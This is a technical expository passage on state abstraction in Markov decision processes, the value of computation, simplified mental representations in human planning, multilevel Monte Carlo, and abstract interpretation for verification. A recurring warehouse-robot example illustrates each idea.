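Natural latents offer a more general answer for some goals, including the one about temperature. If the quantum model makes the same predictions as the old model about two distant parts of the gas, and its latents explain the connection between those parts, then its latents must determine the temperature. The agent can therefore keep its goal even though the new model contains no atoms. A goal about the position of one particular atom would have no such guarantee. But agents usually replace a model because it made wrong predictions, and the guarantee covers only observations that the old model predicted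 correctly.

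## What must a coarse model keep for an agent to act well?

An agent can often choose well with a model that is too coarse to predict well. If the warehouse robot would take the same detour around a pallet as around a forklift, it doesn't need to know which one is blocking the aisle, even though that affects how soon the aisle is likely to clear. How much detail the model can leave out depends on the agent's goal, so the theory starts with models that include rewards.

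### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions and rewards to a Markov chain. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking *a* in *s*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73.

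A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. If no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The optimal action value *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on:

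$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The best action in a state is the one with the highest *Q*\*.

The time to solve an MDP grows only polynomially with the number of states. But in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things the model describes. If an agent can be at any of 60 junctions, and each of 20 aisles can be clear or blocked, the model already has about 63 million states. Merging states is one way to make such a problem manageable.

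### Merging states and actions

The strictest rule for merging is bisimulation, which came from the study of concurrent programs. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig set out a version for MDPs in 2003. Two states *s* and *s*′ may share a block only if, for every action *a* and every block *B*,

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t \in B} T(s,a,t) = \sum_{t \in B} T(s',a,t).$$

The condition on transitions is lumpability, applied to each action separately. If both conditions hold, the best policy for the merged MDP is also optimal in the original. Abel and colleagues use a test problem called Upworld, a grid with ten rows and four columns. The agent can move left, right or up, and earns a reward for reaching the top row. Its column doesn't affect its progress upward or its reward, so the 40 cells reduce to ten states, one for each row.

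Bisimulation misses some obvious simplifications because it requires each action to have the same effect in any two states it merges. Suppose the robot works in a hall five cells wide and three deep, with a pillar in the central cell and a delivery hatch in the middle of the far row. The left half mirrors the right, but bisimulation can't merge the two cells beside the hatch, because moving right reaches the hatch only from the cell on its left.

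An MDP homomorphism can merge them because it relabels actions as well as states. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea in work with Andrew Barto. A function *f* assigns each fine state a coarse state, and for each fine state *s*, a function *g*ₛ assigns each action a coarse action. Rewards must match, and so must the probabilities of moving to each coarse state:

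$$\bar R(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a), \qquad \bar T(f(s), g_s(a), \bar s') = \sum_{s':\, f(s') = \bar s'} T(s,a,s').$$

In the hall, *f* folds the right half onto the left, which reduces the 14 free cells to eight. The coarse actions are forward, back, inward and outward. "Inward" means moving right in the left half and moving left in the right half. In the middle column, moving left or right counts as "outward".

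The robot can plan in the folded hall and then carry the policy back to the real one. If several fine actions count as the same coarse action, it divides the probability equally between them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(\bar a \mid f(s))}{\text{number of actions in } s \text{ that count as } \bar a}.$$

Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the near row, with the pillar between it and the hatch. The coarse policy is to go outward, so the robot goes left or right with probability ½ each. If it goes left, it then moves forward twice and then inward, which now means right. The route is optimal because every fine action has the same *Q*\* as its coarse counterpart. This is the kind of symmetry Rosas used to find closed levels, except that here it swaps actions as well as states.

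Homomorphisms can also remove states that arise only from an agent's ignorance. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) considers agents that learn their position late. If the robot learns its position five steps late, it has to remember the last known cell and its five moves since then. With 14 cells and four possible moves, this gives 14 × 4⁵, or 14,336, combinations. The paper's method merges combinations that imply the same beliefs about the current position. If each move's outcome is certain, this is an exact homomorphism, and at most 14 states remain. If outcomes are uncertain, the homomorphism is only approximate. In simulated control tasks, the method outperformed strong alternatives that keep recent actions as part of the state, especially when delays were long.

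### From the whole model to the best action alone

An agent may be able to act well even if its model merges states with different rewards and transitions. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges five rules for merging states into a hierarchy. Each rule in the table allows more merging than the one above it and preserves less.

| Merged states must have the same | What the coarse model may get wrong |
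|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between blocks | Nothing about rewards or coarse states |
| Value for each action under every policy | Where an action leads |
| Value for each action if the agent then acts optimally | The value of policies that are not optimal |
| Best action, and value for that action | The value of the other actions |
| Best action | The value of every action, and so which one is best |

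States can have equal values but different transitions. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives an example with two low-value and two high-value states. If γ is 0.5, the low states each have value 2/3 and the high states 4/3. One low state gives no reward and always leads to a high state, so its value is 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3. The other gives a reward of 1/6 and leads to a low or a high state with equal probability. The average value of its successors is 1, so its value is 1/6 + 0.5 × 1, which is also 2/3. Bisimulation keeps the two low states separate, but an agent that only needs their values can merge them.

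Merging the two low states can introduce errors if the agent's goals change. Their values are equal only because the difference in their rewards exactly offsets the difference in where they lead. If the reward of 1/6 became 1/5, the values would no longer be equal. A model merged by bisimulation remains exact under any new rewards that depend only on the coarse state and the action, because its transitions are still correct.

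The next rule down in the hierarchy compares values only assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. This is enough for choosing actions, but not for judging how badly a careless driver would do. If merged states share only their best action and its value, the agent also loses accurate values for the other actions, which it needs when the best one becomes unavailable, for example because the ramp is closed.

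It also complicates learning. Suppose the long aisle is the second-best route from a coarse state, and its value differs between the fine states merged into it. The robot's estimate of the route's value is then an average, weighted by how often it has tried the route in each fine state. If those proportions change, the average changes too, and the estimate may never settle. The robot still chooses the right route because the average can't exceed the value of the best action, which is the same in all the merged states.

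The weakest rule drops this last safeguard, so both planning and learning can fail. Hutter gives a counterexample, adapted here to the robot's motors. Fast driving earns a reward of 1 if the motors are cool and 1/6 if they are hot. Slow driving earns 1/2 if they are cool and 0 if they are hot. Fast driving always leaves the motors hot, while slow driving leaves them hot or cool with equal probability. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so fast driving is better at either temperature and the weakest rule allows the robot to drop temperature from its model.

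The coarse model now has one state and needs a single average reward for each style of driving. A robot that always drives fast always has hot motors and averages 1/6, while one that always drives slowly has hot motors half the time and averages 1/4. A robot that compared these averages would choose to drive slowly, although fast driving earns more at every temperature. This example works only if the discount factor γ is below 0.4. Above that, the benefit of letting hot motors cool outweighs the lost reward, so slow driving is better when they are hot. But Hutter says that other examples exist for every discount factor below 1.

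### States that are nearly equal

All these rules require exact equality, which is rare outside symmetrical or invented problems. Abel and colleagues generated random MDPs with 100 states and three actions, where each action leads to one of two randomly chosen states. No two states had identical optimal action values, so exact merging removed no states. Exact rules also often require the agent to solve the original problem before it can tell which states to merge, although merging is meant to avoid that work.

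Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the yes-or-no test of bisimulation with a distance. One version is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(s,a),\, T(t,a)\big) \Big].$$

The first part compares immediate rewards, and the second compares where the action leads. If we picture each distribution over next states as a pile of earth, *W* is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a unit of earth from one state to another takes work equal to the distance *d* between them. This makes the definition of *d* circular, but we can compute it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

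For example, suppose the robot earns 1 for every minute that an aisle is clear, γ is 0.9, and an aisle stays clear once it has been cleared. An aisle blocked by a pallet clears with probability 0.20 each minute, and one blocked by a crate clears with probability 0.21. Bisimulation only classifies the two as different. The distance between them is about 0.11, on a scale where a clear aisle is worth 10. The aisle with the pallet has a value of 6.43 and the one with the crate 6.54, so the distance equals the difference in value. In other cases the distance can be larger than the difference in optimal value, but it is never smaller.

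Small differences in value can still add up when an agent acts on a merged model for a long time. Abel and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose that merged states differ by at most ε in the optimal value of each action. Their proof has three steps:

1. Each action's value in the coarse model is within ε/(1 − γ) of its value in any fine state that belongs there.
2. The coarse model can therefore overrate one action and underrate another by that amount. Choosing the wrong one once, and acting optimally afterwards, costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
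3. An agent that always uses the coarse model may make such a mistake at every step. The discounted sum of these losses is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.2/0.01, or 20. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no policy can have a value above 10, so the loss can never exceed 10 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The limit falls below 10 only when the tolerance ε is below 0.05, and limiting the loss to 1 requires a tolerance of 0.005.

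Guarantees based on comparing models can be weaker still. Abel and colleagues also consider merging states when their rewards and their probabilities of moving to each block differ by at most ε. Their limit on the loss grows with the number of states. For 100 states and γ = 0.9, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006. Much of this weakness comes from allowing a separate error for every block. An earlier limit by Ravindran and Barto, which Lee and colleagues use, depends instead on the total error in the transition probabilities. If rewards match exactly and this total is never more than 0.01, the loss is at most 0.9, regardless of the number of states.

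These limits describe the worst case, and merging often does much less damage. In the experiments by Abel and colleagues, γ was 0.95, so the largest possible value was 20. One task was a small version of Taxi, where the agent picks up passengers and drives them to their destinations. With tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025, the merged model had fewer states and the policy lost no value, although the theorem allowed a loss of at least 16. Beyond 0.025, performance fell sharply. Abel and colleagues suggest that the merged model had lost information the agent needed to finish the task, and an agent that never finishes earns no reward. Performance on the random MDPs declined gradually because those MDPs have many policies nearly as good as the best one.

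However, the researchers solved each problem first and then used the exact action values to decide what to merge. The experiments therefore show that good coarse models exist, not that an agent could find them more cheaply than it could solve the original problem. (How to weigh a smaller model against the reward it loses is the subject of the next section.)

### Acting well without closure

Bisimulation produces a coarse model that is itself an MDP, so the current coarse state and the action are enough to predict the next coarse state. Hutter proves that an agent can act well without this property. In his setting, what happens next may depend on the agent's entire history, and the coarse-graining map sorts histories into a finite set of states. The resulting process on these states usually isn't Markov, but Hutter builds an ordinary MDP on them by averaging the transitions and rewards of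 the histories assigned to each state.

If the histories in a block differ by at most ε in the optimal value of each action, the best policy for this artificial MDP loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², the same limit that Abel and colleagues prove for merged MDPs. This limit holds for any weights in the average. For example, the averaged model gives the wrong odds for where each of his two low-value states leads, but the correct value for both. An agent can therefore choose well with a coarse model that lacks closure, as long as it doesn't rely on that model to forecast where it will end up.

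An agent could learn the averaged MDP by counting how often each action in each coarse state leads to each result. Hutter shows that under mild conditions the observed frequencies converge to the right averages, even if the process isn't Markov. He suggests this may be why learning methods designed for MDPs often work on problems that aren't MDPs.

He also derives a limit on how many coarse states an agent needs, whatever its environment. To lose at most ε′ with |*A*| actions available, it never needs more than

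$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}.$$

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1, this is 9 million states. With four actions it is 81 trillion. These numbers are large, but they don't grow with the size or complexity of the environment. Hutter's map sorts histories by their optimal action values, so an agent that could compute the map would already know what to do. He proposes searching a large collection of candidate maps for one that keeps histories with different values apart, but only sketches how the search would work.

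*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) preserves average values without requiring merged states to have equal values. Each coarse state stands for a fixed mixture of fine states. For a given policy, one step from any of these mixtures must lead to a combination of the same mixtures. The value of each coarse state is then exactly the weighted average of the values of its fine states.

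The coin-toss chain from the section on closure meets this condition. Suppose each head earns 1 and γ is 0.5. The two fine states for heads are worth 1.75 and 1.25, because one is followed by heads and the other by tails. The coarse state "heads" is worth their average, 1.5, even though the coarse model can't predict the next toss at all.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if every fine policy has a coarse counterpart that meets the condition, optimal policies at one level correspond to optimal policies at the other. They describe this requirement as strictly weaker than an MDP homomorphism. It is still demanding because it covers every policy the agent could follow, including those that treat merged states differently. To get an optimal fine policy from a coarse one, every fine state must also have some weight in at least one mixture. Otherwise, the policy could act badly in a state that doesn't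 affect any coarse value. When the condition fails, they look for the closest fit and bound the resulting error. On tasks that included navigation through four rooms and networks of queues, they report that their algorithms trained faster than older ways of merging states and produced policies of competitive quality.

With so many rules in use, researchers often have to prove similar results again for each new one. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a common framework. They describe a system by what it does in one step: what it shows the agent, and where each action leads. From this description they define value functions, safety properties, bisimulation and distances between states, all by the same method. They prove that such properties can be transferred between a fine system and a coarse one if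 the coarse-graining map preserves both parts of the one-step description. This makes the proofs reusable, but the condition is about as strict as bisimulation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many useful abstractions don't meet it. (What a proof in a coarse model guarantees about the fine one is a matter for a later section.)

### Coarse actions that take many steps

None of these rules fits the robot's two models. "Drive to junction 13" is one action on the route map, but a 20-second trip is 2,000 steps in the simulator. A homomorphism pairs single actions with single actions, so it can't connect the two models.

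*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) treats each coarse transition as a claim about what the agent can achieve. If the route map gives a high probability of getting from junction 12 to junction 13, there must be some way of driving that gets the robot there with high probability in few steps. The number of steps matters because discounting makes a slow success worth less than a quick one. The way of driving is an option, meaning a policy for part of the world with a rule for when to stop. These options start when the agent enters a block of fine states and stop when it leaves.

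How easily the robot can leave a block may depend on where it came in. If a junction is a large square with an exit in the north-east corner, a robot that enters from the north is already close to the exit, while one that enters from the south has to cross the whole square. A coarse model that records only "at junction 12" gives both robots the same odds of leaving and the same time to do it. Cipollone and colleagues therefore let the next coarse state depend on the previous one as well as the present one. They don't go further back because earlier blocks are much less informative about where the robot entered, and including them would make the model unwieldy.

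They prove that if the coarse model's predictions are achievable in this sense, the agent can turn a coarse policy into a near-optimal fine one by joining options. It can learn the options for each block separately, as smaller problems with constraints on how it leaves the block, without checking them against a plan for the whole building. The coarse model must be finite, but the fine one may have infinitely many states. Bisimulation and MDP homomorphisms are special cases.

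Their learning algorithm, RARL, finds a near-optimal policy with high probability after a number of trials that grows only polynomially. It also tolerates some errors in the coarse model. If the route map is too optimistic about the reward for using the ramp, the algorithm tries the ramp, finds out what it can really achieve there, and corrects the map. But it can't redraw the junctions. Somebody has to supply the coarse-graining map in advance, and if a junction groups together places that the robot needs to treat differently, RARL has no way to split it. (Methods that learn the division from experience come up in the section on learned levels.)

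## How much detail is worth its cost?

The rules in the last section determine which details an agent can drop without choosing badly, but they don't include the time the agent spends on the details it keeps. An agent with limited time also has to decide which level to use, weighing the benefits of each level against the time it takes.

### The value of a computation

Suppose the robot can reach a bay by two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes. The map estimates 11 minutes for route B, but B actually takes either 8 or 14, with equal probability, and a simulation would show which. Without the simulation, the robot takes route A and arrives in 10 minutes. With it, the robot takes B half the time and arrives in 8 minutes, and otherwise takes A, for an average of 9. The simulation is therefore worth running if it takes less than a minute.

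Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action, whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the cost of computing:

$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a \mid \text{result})\big] - \max_a U(a) - \text{cost}.$$

*U*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*. If each minute has a utility of −1 and the simulation takes *c* minutes, the value of the simulation is −9 − (−10) − *c*, or 1 − *c*.

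A result has value only if it could change the choice. If the simulation could show only 10.5 or 11.5 minutes for route B, the robot would take route A either way. A wider spread makes the simulation more valuable. If B could take either 5 or 17 minutes, the simulation would save 2.5 minutes on average.

The same reasoning applies to the rack of paint from the first section. The long aisle takes 55 seconds and the ramp takes 40, but the rack may tip on the ramp. Suppose it tips with probability *p*, tipping adds ten minutes, and the 8-second simulation always predicts correctly whether it will tip. The average time is then 40 + 600*p* seconds if the robot takes the ramp without checking, and 48 + 15*p* if it runs the simulation first. Checking is the best option if *p* is between about 1.4 and 47 per cent. Below that range the robot should take the ramp without checking, and above it the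 long aisle.

### Deciding how long to decide

To use the formula, the robot needs to know what the simulation might show before running it. Working that out also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out, which could lead to an endless regress. Horvitz and Breese (1990) study a version of this problem in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*. They look for the best way to divide limited time between reasoning about how to reason and carrying out a solution.

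One way to stop the regress is to use a rule so fast that there is little point in asking whether to use it. The robot could record how often simulations changed its route for each type of load, and use that record to decide whether to simulate. Looking it up would take a millisecond, so skipping the lookup would save almost no time. But the record may be a poor guide to a load the robot has never carried.

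Russell and Wefald also simplified by considering one computation at a time, as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can make the agent stop computing too soon. Suppose route B has two halves, and simulating either half is equally likely to raise or lower its 11-minute estimate by 0.8. One simulation can't bring the estimate below 10.2, which is still slower than the 10-minute alternative, so each looks worthless. Simulating both halves brings the estimate down to 9.4 a quarter of the time, which saves 9 seconds on average.

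People seem to adjust how they plan to suit the problem. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, a 2022 article, derives the best planning strategies for someone with limited computing power and uses mouse tracking to show that people adapt their strategies. It also finds that a well-known shortcut, exploring the most promising option first, is nearly optimal in some circumstances but not others.

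### Choosing the variables

So far the robot has chosen between models it already had. Somebody also has to decide which variables a coarse model should contain.

One approach, from Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues' *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014), is to weigh accuracy against computation. It starts with the quantity the modeller wants to predict. For a flock of birds, this might be the position of the flock's centre, so the model needn't predict where each bird will be. The modeller then chooses a map from detailed states to coarse ones, a law for how the coarse states change, and a rule for turning them into predictions. The best combination minimises the total of prediction error, computation, and the work of measuring or calculating the initial coarse state.

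Suppose the route map predicts the robot's arrival to within 6 seconds and takes almost no time to run, while the simulator is accurate to within 1 second and takes 8 seconds. If a second of error is as bad as a second of computing, adding the two gives 6 for the map and 9 for the simulator, so the map is better. If a second of error is three times as bad, the totals are 18 and 11, and the simulator is better.

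Because the modeller first chooses a quantity to predict, this approach also rules out levels that are closed but useless, such as a coarse variable that never changes. *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems* (2014), a response to Wolpert and colleagues, notes that computational mechanics, the field that produced the ε-machine, had already defined optimal predictive models. Wolpert and colleagues also account explicitly for the computation required, but they don't recommend a particular way to measure it.

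Value equivalence is a criterion for agents that use a model only to choose actions. Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed it in 2020. Take a set of policies and a set of functions *v* that assign a value to each state. A model with rewards *R̃* and transitions *T̃* is value equivalent to the true one if, for every state *s* and every π and *v* in those sets,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

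Suppose an aisle leads with equal probability to a junction worth 4 or one worth 8. A model in which the aisle always leads to a junction worth 6 gives the right average, so it passes the test for these values. Like the merged states in the last section, the model may fail if the robot's goal changes. Adding policies and functions to the sets rules out more models, until only the true one is left.

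Even a value-equivalent model may be too complex for a small agent to learn. Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy addressed this in 2022 with an agent that settles for approximate value equivalence. To decide how much to learn, it uses rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of compression with errors. The theory gives the smallest amount of information that a description *X̂* must keep about *X* if the average error, or distortion, is to be no more than *D*:

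$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x \mid x):\; \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)] \le D} I(X;\hat X).$$

For example, suppose each of 1,000 aisles is clear or blocked with equal probability, independently of the others. An exact record takes 1,000 bits. If up to 10 per cent of the entries may be wrong, about 531 bits are enough in principle. For an agent, distortion can be measured by the loss in value instead of the number of wrong entries.

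Rate-distortion theory measures how much information a model keeps but not how long the model takes to run, so an agent short of time also needs a measure like Wolpert and colleagues' computing cost.

### Adding detail during learning

An agent that is new to a task doesn't know how much detail it will need. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, suggests starting with a coarse model and refining it when further learning at that level would bring little benefit. He proves that

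$$\text{error in value} \le \frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learning error is how much the agent's value estimates would change with one more update. The abstraction error measures how differently the fine states grouped into a coarse state behave, using distances like those in the last section. If γ is 0.9 and the abstraction error is 0.2, reducing the learning error from 1 to 0.2 lowers the limit from 12 to 4. Eliminating the remaining learning error would lower it only to 2, so by then it makes sense to refine the model.

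Rosas uses "soft" abstractions, in which a fine state can belong to several coarse states with different probabilities. His algorithm chooses them by minimising

$$I(\bar S;S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A;S,A \mid \bar S) + \beta \times \text{average distortion}.$$

The first two terms are the information kept about states and about actions, and λ sets their relative weight. A small β gives a coarse model. Whenever the learning error falls to about the size of the distortion, the algorithm raises β and continues with a finer model.

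He tested the method on three small tasks: Taxi, the passenger task from the last section; Four Rooms, where the agent has to find its way through a building; and DoorKey, where it needs a key to open a door. The table shows how much of each task remained when the agent first reached optimal performance, compared with the smallest exact homomorphism. Exact bisimulation did not reduce any of the three tasks.

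| Task | State-action pairs | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive method | State part | Action part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

The adaptive figure is the product of the last two columns, an effective size calculated from the number of bits kept. Most of the savings came from states in Four Rooms and from actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off matter only in certain places. The comparison with exact methods is a little unfair, because exact methods preserve every value, while Rosas's method allows errors that don't affect the best policy.

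In a fourth test, an agent had to keep a ring of two to seven computers running. Each computer was more likely to fail if its neighbours were down, and the agent could restart only one at a time. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the full information to get 99 per cent of the best return. The coarse states mainly recorded local patterns of failure.

The largest ring has only 128 states, and Rosas describes the work as a proof of principle. Before his algorithm can compress the fine states and actions, it needs an estimate of how much they differ, which may be hard to obtain in a large problem. The theorem uses the worst-case abstraction error, while the algorithm minimises the average error, so the guarantee applies to the algorithm only under further conditions.

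### What people notice in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues tested whether people choose details in a similar way. Participants steered a circle to a goal on an 11-by-11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. In the planning experiments, they analysed data from 825 people recruited online.

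Their model, value-guided construal, assumes that people plan with a subset *c* of the obstacles. The value of a subset is

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where *U*(π_c) is how well the resulting plan works in the real maze, at a cost of 1 per step, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles in the subset. An obstacle is worth including only if it improves the plan by more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their average ratings broadly matched the model's predictions. The researchers also split the obstacles into two groups by predicted importance, and again by reported awareness. The correlation between the two splits was about 0.5.

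Other mazes included obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best path. The obstacles disappeared once people started moving, and 78 participants later had to say which of two places had contained an obstacle. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence. In another version, people could see an obstacle only while the mouse cursor was over it, and the model helped predict which obstacles they looked at and for how long.

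The researchers used two control groups to test whether people simply remember what they see or pass. One group watched the same patterns for a red dot, and the other followed a trail along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped to explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. It also remained useful alongside ten other predictors, though in the first set of mazes an obstacle's distance from the path explained awareness better than the model did.

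Calculating the model's answer for seven obstacles means making a plan for each of their 128 subsets and testing every plan in the full maze. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do this. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) that finding the best simplification this way takes more work than planning with every obstacle.

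A proposed alternative takes less computation. A person imagines a route with almost no obstacles in mind and checks each step against the picture. If an obstacle is in the way, the person adds it to the mental model and plans again from there. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while may drop out of memory. The person never has to estimate what a detail is worth, which avoids the regress.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho's data. Their model's correlation with people's recall was 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the best version of value-guided construal. The difference was larger for the obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, where the correlations were 0.88 and 0.65 in one set of mazes and 0.95 and 0.74 in the other.

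Value-guided construal and the new model are hard to tell apart from recall in mazes, so Chen and colleagues designed a different test. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles were sure to be in the ball's way but didn't change where it landed. Others could change where it landed but were in its way only about half the time. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the second kind, but people remembered the first kind better. Its predictions correlated with recall at −0.65, while the new model's correlated at 0.84. People therefore seem to remember the obstacles the ball hits in their mental simulations, whether or not those obstacles affect where it lands.

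The robot could plan the same way, choosing a route on the route map and then simulating only the difficult places along it. However, it may settle for a workable route and never examine a better one. The method also requires details that are easy to look up and matter only nearby, as in both of Chen and colleagues' tasks.

Other studies suggest that factors besides value affect what people represent. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalyses two of Ho's experiments and adds a new one. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its nearest neighbours, even after the analysis accounted for value-guided construal. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) reports two online studies in which people avoided the effort of switching between representations as well as the effort of representing detail. This could explain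 why they sometimes keep using an unhelpful view of a problem. The maze tasks are much simpler than most real ones, but *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends Ho's model to a driving simulator, where the planner has to choose which cars to attend to.

### Combining cheap runs with expensive ones

An agent doesn't always have to choose a single level. Wolpert and colleagues suggest using finer models to correct the predictions of coarser ones. Multilevel Monte Carlo, which Michael Giles introduced in 2008, does this for averages. Suppose the robot wants the mean travel time over many random loads and floor conditions. If *F* is the fine model's result and *C* is the coarse model's, then

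$$\mathbb{E}[F] = \mathbb{E}[C] + \mathbb{E}[F-C].$$

The robot can estimate the coarse model's mean output from many runs, since each takes little compute. It can then estimate the mean difference between the two models from a few runs of both on the same random inputs. If the models' outputs are usually close, the difference varies little and a small sample is enough.

Suppose a coarse run takes 1 unit of compute and a fine run takes 100, and each model's results have a variance of 1. The robot needs an estimate with a standard error of 0.01, which means a variance of 0.0001. With the fine model alone, this takes 10,000 runs, or 1,000,000 units of compute.

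Now suppose the difference has a variance of 0.01. With 20,000 coarse runs and 200 paired runs, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{0.01}{200} = 0.0001.$$

The coarse runs take 20,000 units of compute and the pairs take 200 × 101 = 20,200, for a total of about 40,000. Using the fine model alone would take 25 times as much compute for the same precision.

The saving depends on how closely the two models' results rise and fall together from run to run. If the coarse model is always 6 seconds too fast, the correction removes that error. But if the two models' results were unrelated, the difference between them would have a variance of 2, and the combined method would cost over 2,000,000. With these costs, the method is worthwhile only if the correlation between their results is above about 0.6.

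Giles simulated random processes such as share prices at a series of levels, with shorter time steps at each finer level. Reducing the error to a tenth takes little more than 100 times as much work with this method, compared with about 1,000 times as much with the standard simulation method.

The method assumes that the fine model is right (a later section covers how to handle conflicting predictions). It can also miss rare events that only the fine model includes. If a rack tips over on one trip in 1,000, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 200 paired runs will include a tipped rack.

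## When does a result in a coarse model hold for the fine one?

Running more simulations makes the robot less likely to miss a rare event, but some claims have to cover every case. A safety inspector may want proof that the robot never takes the curve faster than 1.5 metres per second, whatever its load, position and starting speed. The simulator has too many states to try them all, so the inspector needs a sound coarse model, meaning that anything the inspector proves in it also holds in the fine model.

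Much of the theory comes from researchers who verify software and hardware. They build a coarse model that allows everything the fine model can do, and possibly more. If nothing can go wrong in the coarse model, nothing can go wrong in the fine one.

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out a general theory of such models in 1977 and called it abstract interpretation. An analyser works through the program once with a description of a whole set of values, such as an interval, instead of running it on one input at a time.

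Two maps connect sets and intervals. Abstraction, α, turns a set of numbers into the smallest interval that contains it. Concretisation, γ, turns an interval back into the set of all the numbers in it. For whole numbers,

$$\alpha(\{1,4,7\}) = [1,7], \qquad \gamma([1,7]) = \{1,2,3,4,5,6,7\}.$$

The round trip adds 2, 3, 5 and 6, but it can never lose a number that was in the original set.

The analyser also needs an interval version *f*# of each operation *f* in the program. The version is sound if it covers every result that the real operation could give:

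$$f(\gamma(I)) \subseteq \gamma(f^{\#}(I)).$$

Doubling, for example, takes the interval [1, 7] to [2, 14], which contains the double of every number in [1, 7]. If every operation on intervals includes all the possible results in this way, the interval at the end of any sequence of them contains every value the program could produce. If the analyser's final interval for speed is [0, 1.4], the program can't command a speed of 1.5.

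However, some of the extra values may look like faults, so a failed proof is not evidence of a fault. To subtract one interval from another, the analyser takes the smallest first number minus the largest second number as the lower end, and the largest first number minus the smallest second number as the upper end. If *x* lies in [0, 10], it puts *x* − *x* in [−10, 10] instead of at 0, because the rule treats the two numbers as unrelated. If the program then divides by *x* − *x* + 5, the analyser calculates a divisor between −5 and 15 and warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because the divisor is always 5.

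An analyser can avoid this false alarm by also recording the differences between variables, but a program with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs. Loops also reduce precision. If a loop adds 1 to a counter on every pass, the counter's interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and may never stop growing. The Cousots' remedy, widening, replaces it with an interval that has no upper bound. The analysis then finishes, but it may lose a bound that the proof needed.

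*Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the field, explains that no general tool can remove every false alarm because the underlying questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for all programs. It adds that industry uses analysers with few or no false alarms for particular families of programs and properties.

### Learning from a false alarm

A false alarm can also show where the coarse model needs more detail. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, turned this into an automatic procedure. It starts from a coarse-graining map that sorts the fine states into blocks, and then repeats four steps:

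1. Build the coarse model. One block leads to another if at least one fine state in the first leads to a fine state in the second.
2. Check the claim in the coarse model. If it holds there, it holds in the fine model too, and the work is done.
3. Otherwise, take a coarse path that breaks the claim, known as a counterexample, and replay it in the fine model.
4. If the replay succeeds, report a real fault. If it fails, split the block where it failed and start again.

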